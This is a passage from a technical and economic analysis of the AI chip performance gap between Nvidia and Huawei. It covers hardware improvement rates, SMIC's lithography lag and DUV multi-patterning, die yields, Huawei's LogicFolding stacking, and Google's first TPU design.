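At these rates, a four-year lag would produce a 7.0-fold gap in arithmetic and a 2.3-fold gap in memory bandwidth. The actual gaps between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT are 6.75-fold in FP4 arithmetic and 2-fold in memory bandwidth. FP16 speed per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year, so the same lag would produce a 3.9-fold gap, close to the 3.4-fold gap implied by Epoch AI's assumed prices. The agreement is partly luck, but it shows why Huawei looks closer on memory than on arithmetic: memory has improved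 more slowly, so a four-year lag leaves a smaller gap.

The 1.43-year doubling time includes a large jump that Nvidia cannot easily repeat. Nvidia introduced FP16 circuits in 2016 and tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction, in 2017. Together these raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Growth of 62.3 percent a year over 18 years compounds to about 6,000-fold. Without the tenfold jump, the total would be about 600-fold, the doubling time would be roughly 1.9 years, and a four-year lag would mean about a fourfold gap.

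Earlier studies by Epoch AI found growth of only 36 percent a year at FP16, or a doubling every 2.25 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI's broader sample of 170 devices and its separate treatment of tensor cores. Epoch AI's newer estimate, 60 percent a year since 2015, implies a doubling every 1.5 years, which roughly agrees with Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure.

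All these figures are theoretical peaks. Nvidia's published speeds assume a boost clock that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats, and the study includes no tests of real programs. The study is therefore better evidence of how fast specifications improve than of how fast it gets cheaper to train AI models or use them to answer questions.

### Where the gains came from

In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated how much each of four kinds of improvement had contributed to a 1,000-fold increase in single-chip speed over ten years (Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*). *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the Blackwell generation, for an increase of about 5,000-fold in 12 years. Because the contributions multiply, the last column of the table converts them into doublings, which can be added.

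| Source of the gain | Over 10 years | Over 12 years | Doublings over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 5.0 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Process node | 2.5× | 3× | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |
| A second large die | – | 2× | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | 12.2 |

Nvidia moved from 28 nm to TSMC's 4 nm process, a refined version of 5 nm, over those 12 years. According to Dally, this change accounted for fewer than two of the 12 doublings in chip speed. If Nvidia's chips had improved only through the process node, their speed would have doubled every 7.6 years, and they would have been only 1.4 times as fast as those of a follower four years behind.

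Dally's lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) explains the larger gains. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy needed grows with the square of their length. Halving the length cuts the energy to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips did most of their deep-learning arithmetic with 32-bit numbers in 2012 and can now use 4-bit ones.

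Complex instructions save energy because they do more arithmetic each time the chip fetches and decodes an instruction. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a 45 nm process, compared with 1.5 for a single multiplication and addition. The early chips therefore spent 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction does 128 operations with the same 30 picojoules of overhead, and the arithmetic uses 110. In Nvidia's current chips, the overhead is down to about 11 percent of the energy used for arithmetic.

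Dally's factor of 3 probably understates TSMC's contribution to Nvidia's progress. He measures it by performance per watt, which leaves out the space that smaller transistors free up. Transistor density rose about eightfold between 28 nm and 5 nm, on Stratechery's figures, so a 28 nm die would have had room for far fewer tensor cores, however efficient each one was. Dally's slides put the improvement in efficiency at 1,250-fold, so a further factor of four in speed came with a fourfold increase in power.

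Even so, the breakdown is good news for a follower, because short number formats and matrix instructions are circuit design ideas that a company can use on an old manufacturing process. Huawei has already done this with its 950 series, which has FP8 and FP4 modes, while the earlier 910C lacked even FP8.

AMD's experience shows how quickly a follower can close a gap in design. AMD competes with Nvidia and, like Nvidia, has access to TSMC's factories and HBM. In 2017, before AMD had matrix circuits, Nvidia's best data-centre chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at FP16. By 2025, AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia's B300 kept a large advantage at 32-bit precision, and Nvidia's software remained ahead.

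### How much is left

Some of the largest gains cannot be repeated. Eliminating the remaining instruction overhead would save only about a tenth of the energy. Number formats have halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve only twice more before each number is a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking. They therefore reject "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, as a forecast, because its doubling time of 0.8 years comes from comparing a 16-bit speed from 2016 with a 4-bit speed from 2024.

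Dally is more optimistic. In 2024 he expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. If all of that gain turned into speed, speed could keep doubling every 1.43 years for almost five years, until about 2029. He also expected a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised AI models, but Huawei's customers can use such models too.

Nvidia's recent chips offer some support for both views. The H100 of 2022 performs 1,979 teraFLOP/s at FP8, and the B300 of 2025 performs about 4,500, or 2.3 times as many. At that rate, speed doubles every two and a half years. But the B300 has two large dies and the H100 has one, so FP8 speed per die rose by only about 14 percent. Most of the B300's advantage comes from its FP4 mode, which the H100 lacks and which is about three times as fast as the B300's FP8 mode.

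Nvidia stayed on the 5 nm family of processes from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell, but its next generation, Rubin, moves to N3P. Epoch AI's projections imply that Rubin will reach about 35 petaFLOP/s at FP4, 2.6 times the speed of the B300, roughly a year after the B300. Transistor density rises about 1.6-fold in the same step, which could account for half of the speedup, measured in doublings. Nvidia's progress therefore shows no general slowdown yet, and a new process node can still make a substantial difference after a long wait.

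### SMIC's lag behind TSMC

A slowdown could also help by shortening the lag. The dates when TSMC and SMIC began volume production show no sign of this. SMIC's dates for 28 nm and 14 nm come from its own announcements.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 nm (TSMC), 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | by 2028, if N+4 arrives as expected | up to 8 years |

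The 7 nm lag depends on what counts as volume production. SMIC had already made a simpler 7 nm chip in 2022, and Stratechery dates TSMC's process to 2019 rather than 2018. With those dates, the lag would be three years.

The last row compares densities because SMIC's process names do not correspond to TSMC's. SMIC's N+3 falls between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes in density. Epoch AI expects the next version, N+4, to reach 137 MTr/mm², nearly the same as TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. It also expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC may well start making phone chips on N+4 earlier, so the eight-year gap is an upper estimate.

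SMIC's lag behind TSMC grew when TSMC adopted EUV. SMIC could not overtake TSMC by learning from its difficulties, because TSMC had solved them with equipment that SMIC cannot buy.

Yet the density gap has not grown with the lag. Epoch AI puts it at a factor of about 2 now, comparing N3P with N+3, and expects it to stay there until 2030. Under the formula, a gap of 2 means that the follower is one doubling time behind. If SMIC's lag lengthens towards eight years and the gap remains at 2, TSMC's doubling time must also have lengthened to about eight years. That is close to the 7.6 years implied by N2's improvement in logic density. Chiang's argument is therefore right about density, but only because TSMC has slowed as much as SMIC has.

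In 2023 Nikkei Asia found a shorter lag by comparing SMIC with Intel. By its analysis, Intel's lead had shrunk from at least four or five years to about three, or from more than two generations to one and a half. Intel had by then fallen behind TSMC and Samsung, which were producing 3 nm chips while it was at the 5 nm mark, and it had been unable to make 7 nm chips economically with DUV. SMIC was catching up with a company that had stalled, as Hutcheson's comparison with runners would suggest. But a stalled leader can recover. Intel had access to EUV and has since reached the 3 nm generation, while SMIC has yet to match TSMC's 5 nm density.

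Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that a lag caused by export controls will last. They point to Britain's controls on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from American and European competitors. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how long China might need to catch up. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030.

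### Two companies' roadmaps

Density accounts for little of the present gap between Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia makes the B300 on a 4 nm process, which is only about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3. The B300 also has roughly twice as much logic silicon. Its two dies are each near the maximum size of about 850 mm², while the two in Huawei's 950 series are about 400 mm² each. Together, density and area account for a factor of about 2.5. The B300 is 4.5 times as fast at FP8, so circuit design, clock speed and power account for the remaining factor of about 1.8. At FP4, where the B300 is unusually fast, the gap grows by another factor of 1.5, to 6.75.

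SMIC's weaker process probably limits die size as well as transistor density. The older 910C had two dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC made many of these dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 because SMIC would have had to throw away too many large ones.

Forecasts of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei compare the companies' published roadmaps. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire put the gap at a factor of about 5 and expected it to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. He used total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operand. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces. McGuire took this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to produce advanced chips in China, and expected no Huawei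 chip to beat Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027.

Epoch AI's forecast of 17.5 for 2027 is almost the same. Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 until the 970 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared. Huawei plans to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970. Since N+4 is only about 20 percent denser than N+3, most of this fourfold increase will have to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

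Huawei has changed its schedule since Epoch AI made this forecast. On 17 September 2026, its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced that the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). The previous roadmap scheduled the whole 960 series for the fourth quarter of 2027 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). The 970 is still due in 2028, and the 980 is to follow in 2029 with a further doubling.

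The earlier date changes the 2027 forecast considerably. The 17.5-fold gap compares Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s with the 950's 2. The 960 should reach about 4, which would cut the gap to roughly 9-fold. Huawei had scheduled the 960 for the end of 2027 but now plans to have it ready in the first three months of the year. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) says the 960PR will have twice the expected FP4 performance. If that is right, and the expected figure was also 4 petaFLOP/s, the gap with Rubin would narrow to about 4.4-fold.

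Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand, so a chip that is ready may still be scarce. The new schedule also does little to shorten the lag. The 960DT should have about the same FP8 speed as the H100, which will be more than four years old when the 960DT appears.

Some analysts think comparing individual chips is a poor way to measure the gap. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley argues in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that the "effective gap is narrowing" because Huawei is improving its packaging, networks and software. That could be true of whole systems even while the gap between chips grows.

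### Which slowdown would matter

Even slower progress in transistor density would not help Huawei much. The density gap is already only about a factor of 2. If TSMC stopped improving, SMIC would still need to double its density without EUV to close the gap. Nvidia would also keep whatever advantage it has in die size, packaging and circuit design.

A slowdown in Nvidia's overall rate of improvement would matter far more. Suppose Huawei doubles performance every year, as it has promised, and the gap in early 2027 is ninefold. If Nvidia's chips continue to double in performance every 1.43 years, the gap falls to about sixfold after two years, and Huawei needs around ten years to draw level. If Nvidia's doubling time lengthens to three years, the gap falls to about 3.5-fold after two years and closes in less than five. Yearly doubling is a generous assumption for Huawei, which has announced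 it only as far as 2029 and will get little help from its process node.

Nvidia's progress is most likely to slow in number formats, since these produced its largest gains and have the least room left. Huawei already has 4-bit arithmetic, so it could use the slowdown to copy Nvidia's remaining advantages in circuit design, much as AMD did. But it would run out of shorter formats at the same point as Nvidia, and both would then depend more on how much silicon they can fit into a package. Nvidia has the denser process and expects to stack logic dies in 2028, two years before Huawei plans to do so in an Ascend chip.

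## Packing in more transistors without EUV

SMIC has to print its finest circuits on machines designed for coarser ones. By repeating patterning steps, it has matched the transistor density of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-generation process. Further gains on a single layer of silicon look slow and expensive, so Huawei also puts several dies in one package. In its latest phones, Huawei has begun stacking one layer of logic on another.

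### How multi-patterning works

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = *k*₁ × *λ* / NA

The pitch is the distance between the centres of adjacent lines. *λ* is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. *k*₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so its smallest half-pitch is 36 nm, which is a pitch of about 72 nm. In practice, factories stay nearer 80 nm.

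SMIC's N+3 process has much finer features than this. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut up a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and measured it under an electron microscope. Its transistors sit on thin ridges of silicon, called fins, at a pitch of about 32 nm. They infer that SMIC makes the fins roughly as follows:

1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 128 nm.
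2. The factory coats the wafer with a thin film, which also covers the sides of each line.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides.
4. It dissolves the original lines. Each leaves behind two thin walls, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with these walls as the starting lines, which halves the pitch again to 32 nm.
6. It etches the pattern into the silicon and uses further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

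Stopping after step 4 gives double patterning, and the second round gives quadruple patterning. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the fins and for the lowest layer of wiring, which has a pitch of 32.5 nm. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. The lowest wiring layer on TSMC's N6 has a pitch of about 40 nm, so it also needs only double patterning.

Each round adds coating, etching and cleaning, and each cut needs another mask and more time on the lithography machine. A wafer therefore spends longer in the factory, and SMIC needs more equipment for the same monthly output. Each extra step can also damage the wafer. If each one ruined 0.1 percent of the dies, a hundred extra steps would ruin about 10 percent.

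Small errors also build up. The cuts have to land on lines only 32 nm apart, and each exposure has its own alignment error. Uneven walls produce uneven wires, and N+3's narrowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width. It is hard to tell from outside how much these problems hurt SMIC's production, because the company does not publish yields or cycle times (how long a wafer spends in the factory) for these processes.

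### SMIC's 7 nm family

N+3 is SMIC's third 7 nm-class process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030 and found it significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 5 percent more than TSMC's N6 and half as many as its N3P.

Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors laid out in rows. The density of a process is roughly inversely proportional to the cell height times the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. The table applies this to SMIC's present process and its likely successors. The N+4 and N+5 figures are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could achieve, since it has announced no such specifications.

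| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 |

From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced both dimensions of each cell by 9.5 percent, which cut its area by 18 percent. Part of the reduction came from finer printing and part from rearranging the cell. SMIC uses only two fins per transistor, places the electrical contact directly on top of the transistor instead of beside it, and leaves a narrower gap between neighbouring cells. Each of these changes saves space only once, since a contact already on top of the transistor, for example, cannot be moved there again.

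N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible by itself, but expect the whole step to be harder and take longer than the last one. For N+5, SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as TSMC is doing with A16. That would relax some of the finest pitches, but SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides. Even then, N+5 would be 27 percent less dense than N3P.

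Density is also a poor guide to speed or power use. The main processor core in Apple's 2020 M1 chip, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is 57 percent faster than the Kirin 9030's when both draw about 4.5 watts. Much of the difference comes from Apple's design, which does 35 percent more work per clock cycle. The rest comes from a clock speed about 16 percent higher, and TSMC's process probably contributed to that.

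SMIC may not remain the only Chinese company with these processes. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on government orders.

### China's own EUV machines

Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists in late September 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV. He called EUV essential for advanced chips and described Huawei's stacking technique as a way to improve chips while access to technology is restricted, according to 凤凰网's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

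Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The builders used parts from older ASML machines, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. Precision optics remain a major obstacle, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

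The prototype had still produced no chips in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Even after a first working chip, SMIC would need several machines that run reliably day and night to reach volume production. Epoch AI's expectation that Chinese machines will arrive only after 2030 therefore fits what Reuters' sources said.

China also has trouble making DUV machines, the older type. James estimates that it makes about five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and urging SMIC to use their tools, but their most advanced machine contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. For now, SMIC's multi-patterning depends on imported machines.

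### Why large dies suffer most

A factory that makes good phone chips can still struggle with AI chips, because AI chips are much larger. Suppose defects land at random on a wafer, with an average of *D* per square millimetre. A die of area *A* then has *D* × *A* defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

*Y* = exp(−*D* × *A*)

Epoch AI applies this to the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and assumes a 70 percent yield. Solving 0.70 = exp(−137 × *D*) gives *D* = 0.0026, or one defect for every 384 mm². A 400 mm² die has 1.04 defects on average, so its yield is exp(−1.04), or 35 percent. The table also shows results for a better and a worse factory, since 70 percent is only an assumption.

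| Die | Area | If phone chips yield 50% | If phone chips yield 70% | If phone chips yield 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 3% | 18% | 60% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 2% | 12% | 54% |

The Ascend 950's smaller dies let Huawei make more packages from each wafer. Ignoring waste at the edges, a 300 mm wafer holds 177 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 35 percent, 62 of them work, enough for 31 two-die packages. The same wafer holds 106 dies of 665 mm², of which 19 work, enough for only nine packages. Each smaller package contains 40 percent less logic silicon, but the wafer gives Huawei twice as much working silicon in total.

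Switching to smaller dies would hardly be worthwhile in a factory with higher yields. If 90 percent of phone chips worked, smaller dies would increase the amount of working silicon by only 23 percent. Huawei switched to smaller dies as it came to depend more on SMIC, which is therefore indirect evidence that SMIC's yields are well below TSMC's.

The formula probably underestimates usable yields for large dies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer untouched, and a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. Even so, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. In May, the firm wrote in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging would allow reasonable yields and large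 volumes. Huawei has taken this approach with the 950.

### Several dies side by side

Splitting a large die in two lets Huawei use more of its silicon only if it tests the dies before packaging them. If each 400 mm² die has a 35 percent chance of working, the chance that two untested dies both work is 0.35 × 0.35, or 12 percent, the same as for one 800 mm² die. By testing first and packaging only the good dies, Huawei can use 35 percent of its silicon instead of 12 percent.

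Packaging causes further losses. If the factory attaches each part successfully 99 percent of the time, it completes 94 percent of packages with two logic dies and four memory stacks. For a package with ten logic dies and 20 memory stacks, roughly what TSMC plans for 2028, the figure falls to 74 percent. One failed attachment in the larger package can also waste 29 good parts, including scarce HBM.

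Huawei will need much larger packages to meet its targets. It plans a fourfold speedup from the Ascend 950 to the 970, but N+4 would supply only a factor of 1.2, leaving a factor of 3.3. If Huawei got the rest entirely from extra silicon and kept its dies at 400 mm², the 970 would need six or seven dies instead of two. Better circuits or higher clock speeds would reduce that number.

Nvidia can also combine multiple dies in one package, and its dies are denser. TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the area of a maximum-size die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Packaging can therefore improve Huawei's chips a great deal without necessarily bringing them any closer to Nvidia's.

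### Stacking logic on logic

Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack logic vertically. Stacking is an old idea, and AMD already places memory above or below its processor dies. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2026) calls LogicFolding simply a new name for advanced packaging. He notes that stacked logic has been around for five decades and has made little headway because of cost and heat.

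LogicFolding goes further than most earlier stacking because it splits a single block of logic between two dies. Some signals can then take a short vertical connection to the other die instead of a longer wire across their own. Long wires slow signals down and need amplifying circuits (buffers), which take up space and power. Shorter wires need fewer buffers, and if the slowest path on the chip becomes faster, the chip can run at a higher clock speed.

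This requires an enormous number of connections between the two layers. The solder balls traditionally used in HBM stacks are too large and too far apart. Hybrid bonding instead joins small copper pads set into the insulating surface of each wafer. The factory polishes both wafers until they are almost perfectly flat, aligns them, presses them together so that the insulating surfaces stick, and heats them until the copper pads expand and fuse. Huawei's design has more than 50 million of these bonds, according to HardverFokusz's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026). Spread evenly over a die of 140 mm², about the size of the Kirin 9030, they would be less than 2 micrometres apart.

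### What the phone chip has shown

Huawei launched its first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). LogicFolding is therefore a working product, but Huawei uses it sparingly. According to 凤凰网, only the most expensive models in the new Mate 90 phone series have folded chips, while the standard and Pro models use conventional ones. Even in the folded chips, Huawei has stacked only the most critical parts.

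The company reports 54 percent more density than in the previous generation, 41 percent less power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the chip cannot deliver the power saving and the higher clock speed at the same time. The power saving is for the folded chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, compared with the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts, while the higher clock speed requires 1.1 volts.

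Lower voltage and clock speed explain almost all of the power saving. Switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so the changes in voltage and frequency alone multiply it by (0.9/1.1)² × (2.5/2.75) = 0.61, a reduction of 39 percent. The shorter wires and fewer buffers seem to have lowered the capacitance by only about 3 percent. Folding may still be responsible for much of the saving, since Huawei describes the two settings as equal in performance, and faster signal paths would let the chip work at a lower voltage. Showing how much folding contributed would require an independent test of both chips at several voltages.

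The density gain needs even more careful interpretation, because Huawei divides the number of transistors in the whole stack by the area of its footprint. Its figures are also higher than the usual measure would give, even for an unfolded chip. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's roadmap figures to the usual measure, which lowers each by about a quarter. The 2026 figure in the last column uses the same conversion.

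| Year | Huawei's figure (MTr/mm²) | On the usual scale (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, unfolded | 155 | 114 |
| 2026 | 238 | about 175 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 |

Huawei describes its 2031 target as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. The target is 400 on Huawei's own scale, but two full layers at the 2025 density would reach only 310. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that a third layer, some use of EUV, or much denser printing with DUV could make up the difference.

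Stacking also puts more transistors into a package without getting more out of each wafer. If both layers are the same size, Huawei uses twice as much silicon for 1.54 times as many transistors, or 30 percent more silicon per transistor. Bonding the layers adds to the cost. A real 1.4 nm process would fit in the extra transistors without using more silicon. Epoch AI expects a folded chip to remain behind one made on such a process in power efficiency, yield and cost.

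### From a phone chip to an AI chip

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several more generations of phone chips before the first folded Ascend arrives in 2030. Phone chips are a much easier place to start because they are small and run cool. They also sell in large numbers, which gives the factory practice. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 and has begun testing the 2027 version, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

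Heat is the best-known difficulty. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, or about 0.07 watts per square millimetre. A Blackwell package uses 1,000 watts or more across two dies of about 850 mm² each, which is at least eight times as much per square millimetre. A second layer adds heat to the same footprint, and heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to pass through the other layer.

He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, answered this objection in a paper of 4 September 2026. She argues that much of a modern chip's power goes into sending signals along wires, so shorter wires generate less heat. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, in her data, the first folded chip runs cooler than its unfolded predecessor.

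This is consistent with Huawei's other figures, but only at the lower voltage. A 41 percent cut in power and a 54 percent rise in density give 0.59 × 1.54 = 0.91, or 9 percent less power per square millimetre. At 1.1 volts and the higher clock speed, the same circuit would use roughly 70 percent more power per square millimetre than before. An AI chip could also run slowly to stay cool, but it would lose some of the arithmetic speed that Huawei wants from stacking.

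Power delivery gets harder for similar reasons. At 0.9 volts, a 10-watt phone chip draws about 11 amps and a 1,000-watt AI chip draws about 1,100. In a stack, much of this current has to pass through one layer to reach the other. It travels through vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias, which take up space that could have held transistors.

Yield may be the most serious problem. When a factory bonds two whole wafers, it cannot choose which dies to pair, so bad dies ruin good ones. If 70 percent of phone-sized dies work, as Epoch AI assumes, about half of the stacks made from two of them would work. The figure falls to 12 percent for two 400 mm² dies and to less than 2 percent for two 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. Placing tested dies one at a time would avoid some of this waste, but half of a divided logic block is hard to test until the other half is attached.

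Stacking can therefore cancel the benefit Huawei gained by splitting its AI chips into smaller dies. SMIC would have to cut its defect density to a third of the assumed level for half of the stacks with two 400 mm² layers to work. At that density, 89 percent of ordinary phone chips would work. SMIC has until 2030 to reach that level, and its mature processes should improve with practice, but moving to N+4 before then could introduce new defects.

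Designers also need software that can lay out a circuit in several layers, and Huawei cannot buy the leading American design tools. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, but Ahmad and Wagner say it is not a replacement for a full set of commercial tools. Hutcheson considers the quality of China's design software the biggest unknown in Huawei's plan, though he thinks the industry could become a major disruptive force.

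### China's packaging industry and Nvidia's head start

Stacking suits China's strengths better than lithography does. Foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory. Flash is much easier to stack than logic, since it runs cooler and tolerates defects, but YMTC's experience means China does not have to learn the technique from scratch.

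Chinese companies can also still buy most of the equipment. Export controls do not specifically cover the machines that align and bond wafers, many of which come from the Austrian company EV Group. But the United States does control some of the tools for making through-silicon vias, which will matter more when Huawei tries to stack three or more layers. Chinese alternatives are also appearing, such as the hybrid bonder that the toolmaker Naura unveiled in March 2026.

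Equipment sales suggest that Chinese companies are preparing to use hybrid bonding on a larger scale. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for bonding individual dies to wafers, earned about 27 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. This is only a rough signal, because Besi also sells other packaging machines and LogicFolding depends more on the wafer-to-wafer bonders made by EV Group, which does not publish its sales.

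Huawei's competitors can also stack dies, and their dies are denser to begin with. AMD's MI450X, a 2026 chip, has a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by Huawei's method of counting, it has 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target.

Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, using TSMC's A16 process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, while the unfolded Ascend 970 of the same year would have 137 million. The density gap would grow from about twofold to almost fourfold. It would be somewhat smaller if Nvidia, like AMD, made one layer on an older process.

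The first folded Ascend could undo most of that increase in 2030. If it matched the density Huawei plans for its phone chips that year, 215 million transistors per square millimeter on the usual scale, the gap with Feynman would fall to about 2.3 times. Huawei would still be slightly further behind in density than it is today, and Nvidia could be shipping Feynman's successor by then.

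## Designing around older transistors

A chip designer can also improve performance without better transistors. Google did this in 2015 with a chip 13 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU of the same process generation. Chinese companies now hope for similar gains from 14 nm and 7 nm processes. Most of these designs would work at least as well on TSMC's newest processes, so they do more to make Huawei's chips useful than to close the gap with Nvidia.

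A processor that has to run any program needs circuits to decode instructions, predict which one comes next and store recent data nearby. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, in an order that software can work out in advance, so a chip built for them can drop most of these circuits and use the space for multipliers. It can also save energy by using each number many times after fetching it, since reading from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. Software can schedule data to arrive just before the multipliers need it, so fewer of them sit idle.

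### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. In response, it designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares the TPU with the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU that Google was using at the time.

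The TPU's main computing unit is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. The chip first loads one weight (a number the network learned in training) into each multiplier. Input values then enter from the left and pass from one multiplier to the next, so a single read from memory supplies 256 multiplications. Each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 MHz, that gives 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second. Control circuits take up only 2 percent of the die.

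| | TPU | Nvidia K80 (one die) | Intel Haswell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 28 nm | 22 nm |
| Die area | at most 331 mm² | 561 mm² | 662 mm² |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
| Power when busy | 40 W | 98 W | 145 W |
| Speed, average of six networks | 14.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Speed, weighted by Google's use | 29.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

The six networks represented 95 percent of Google's demand. On average, the TPU ran them 13 times as fast as the GPU, or 15 times when weighted by use. Both chips were made at 28 nm, so smaller transistors explain none of the difference. The TPU's theoretical peak was also about twice that of Nvidia's later P40, a 16 nm chip with a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

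Part of the TPU's advantage came from using 8-bit integers, while the GPU did 32-bit arithmetic. Google's response-time limits also favoured the TPU. One application had to answer 99 percent of requests within about 7 milliseconds, which held the GPU to 37 percent of its maximum throughput and the TPU to 80 percent.

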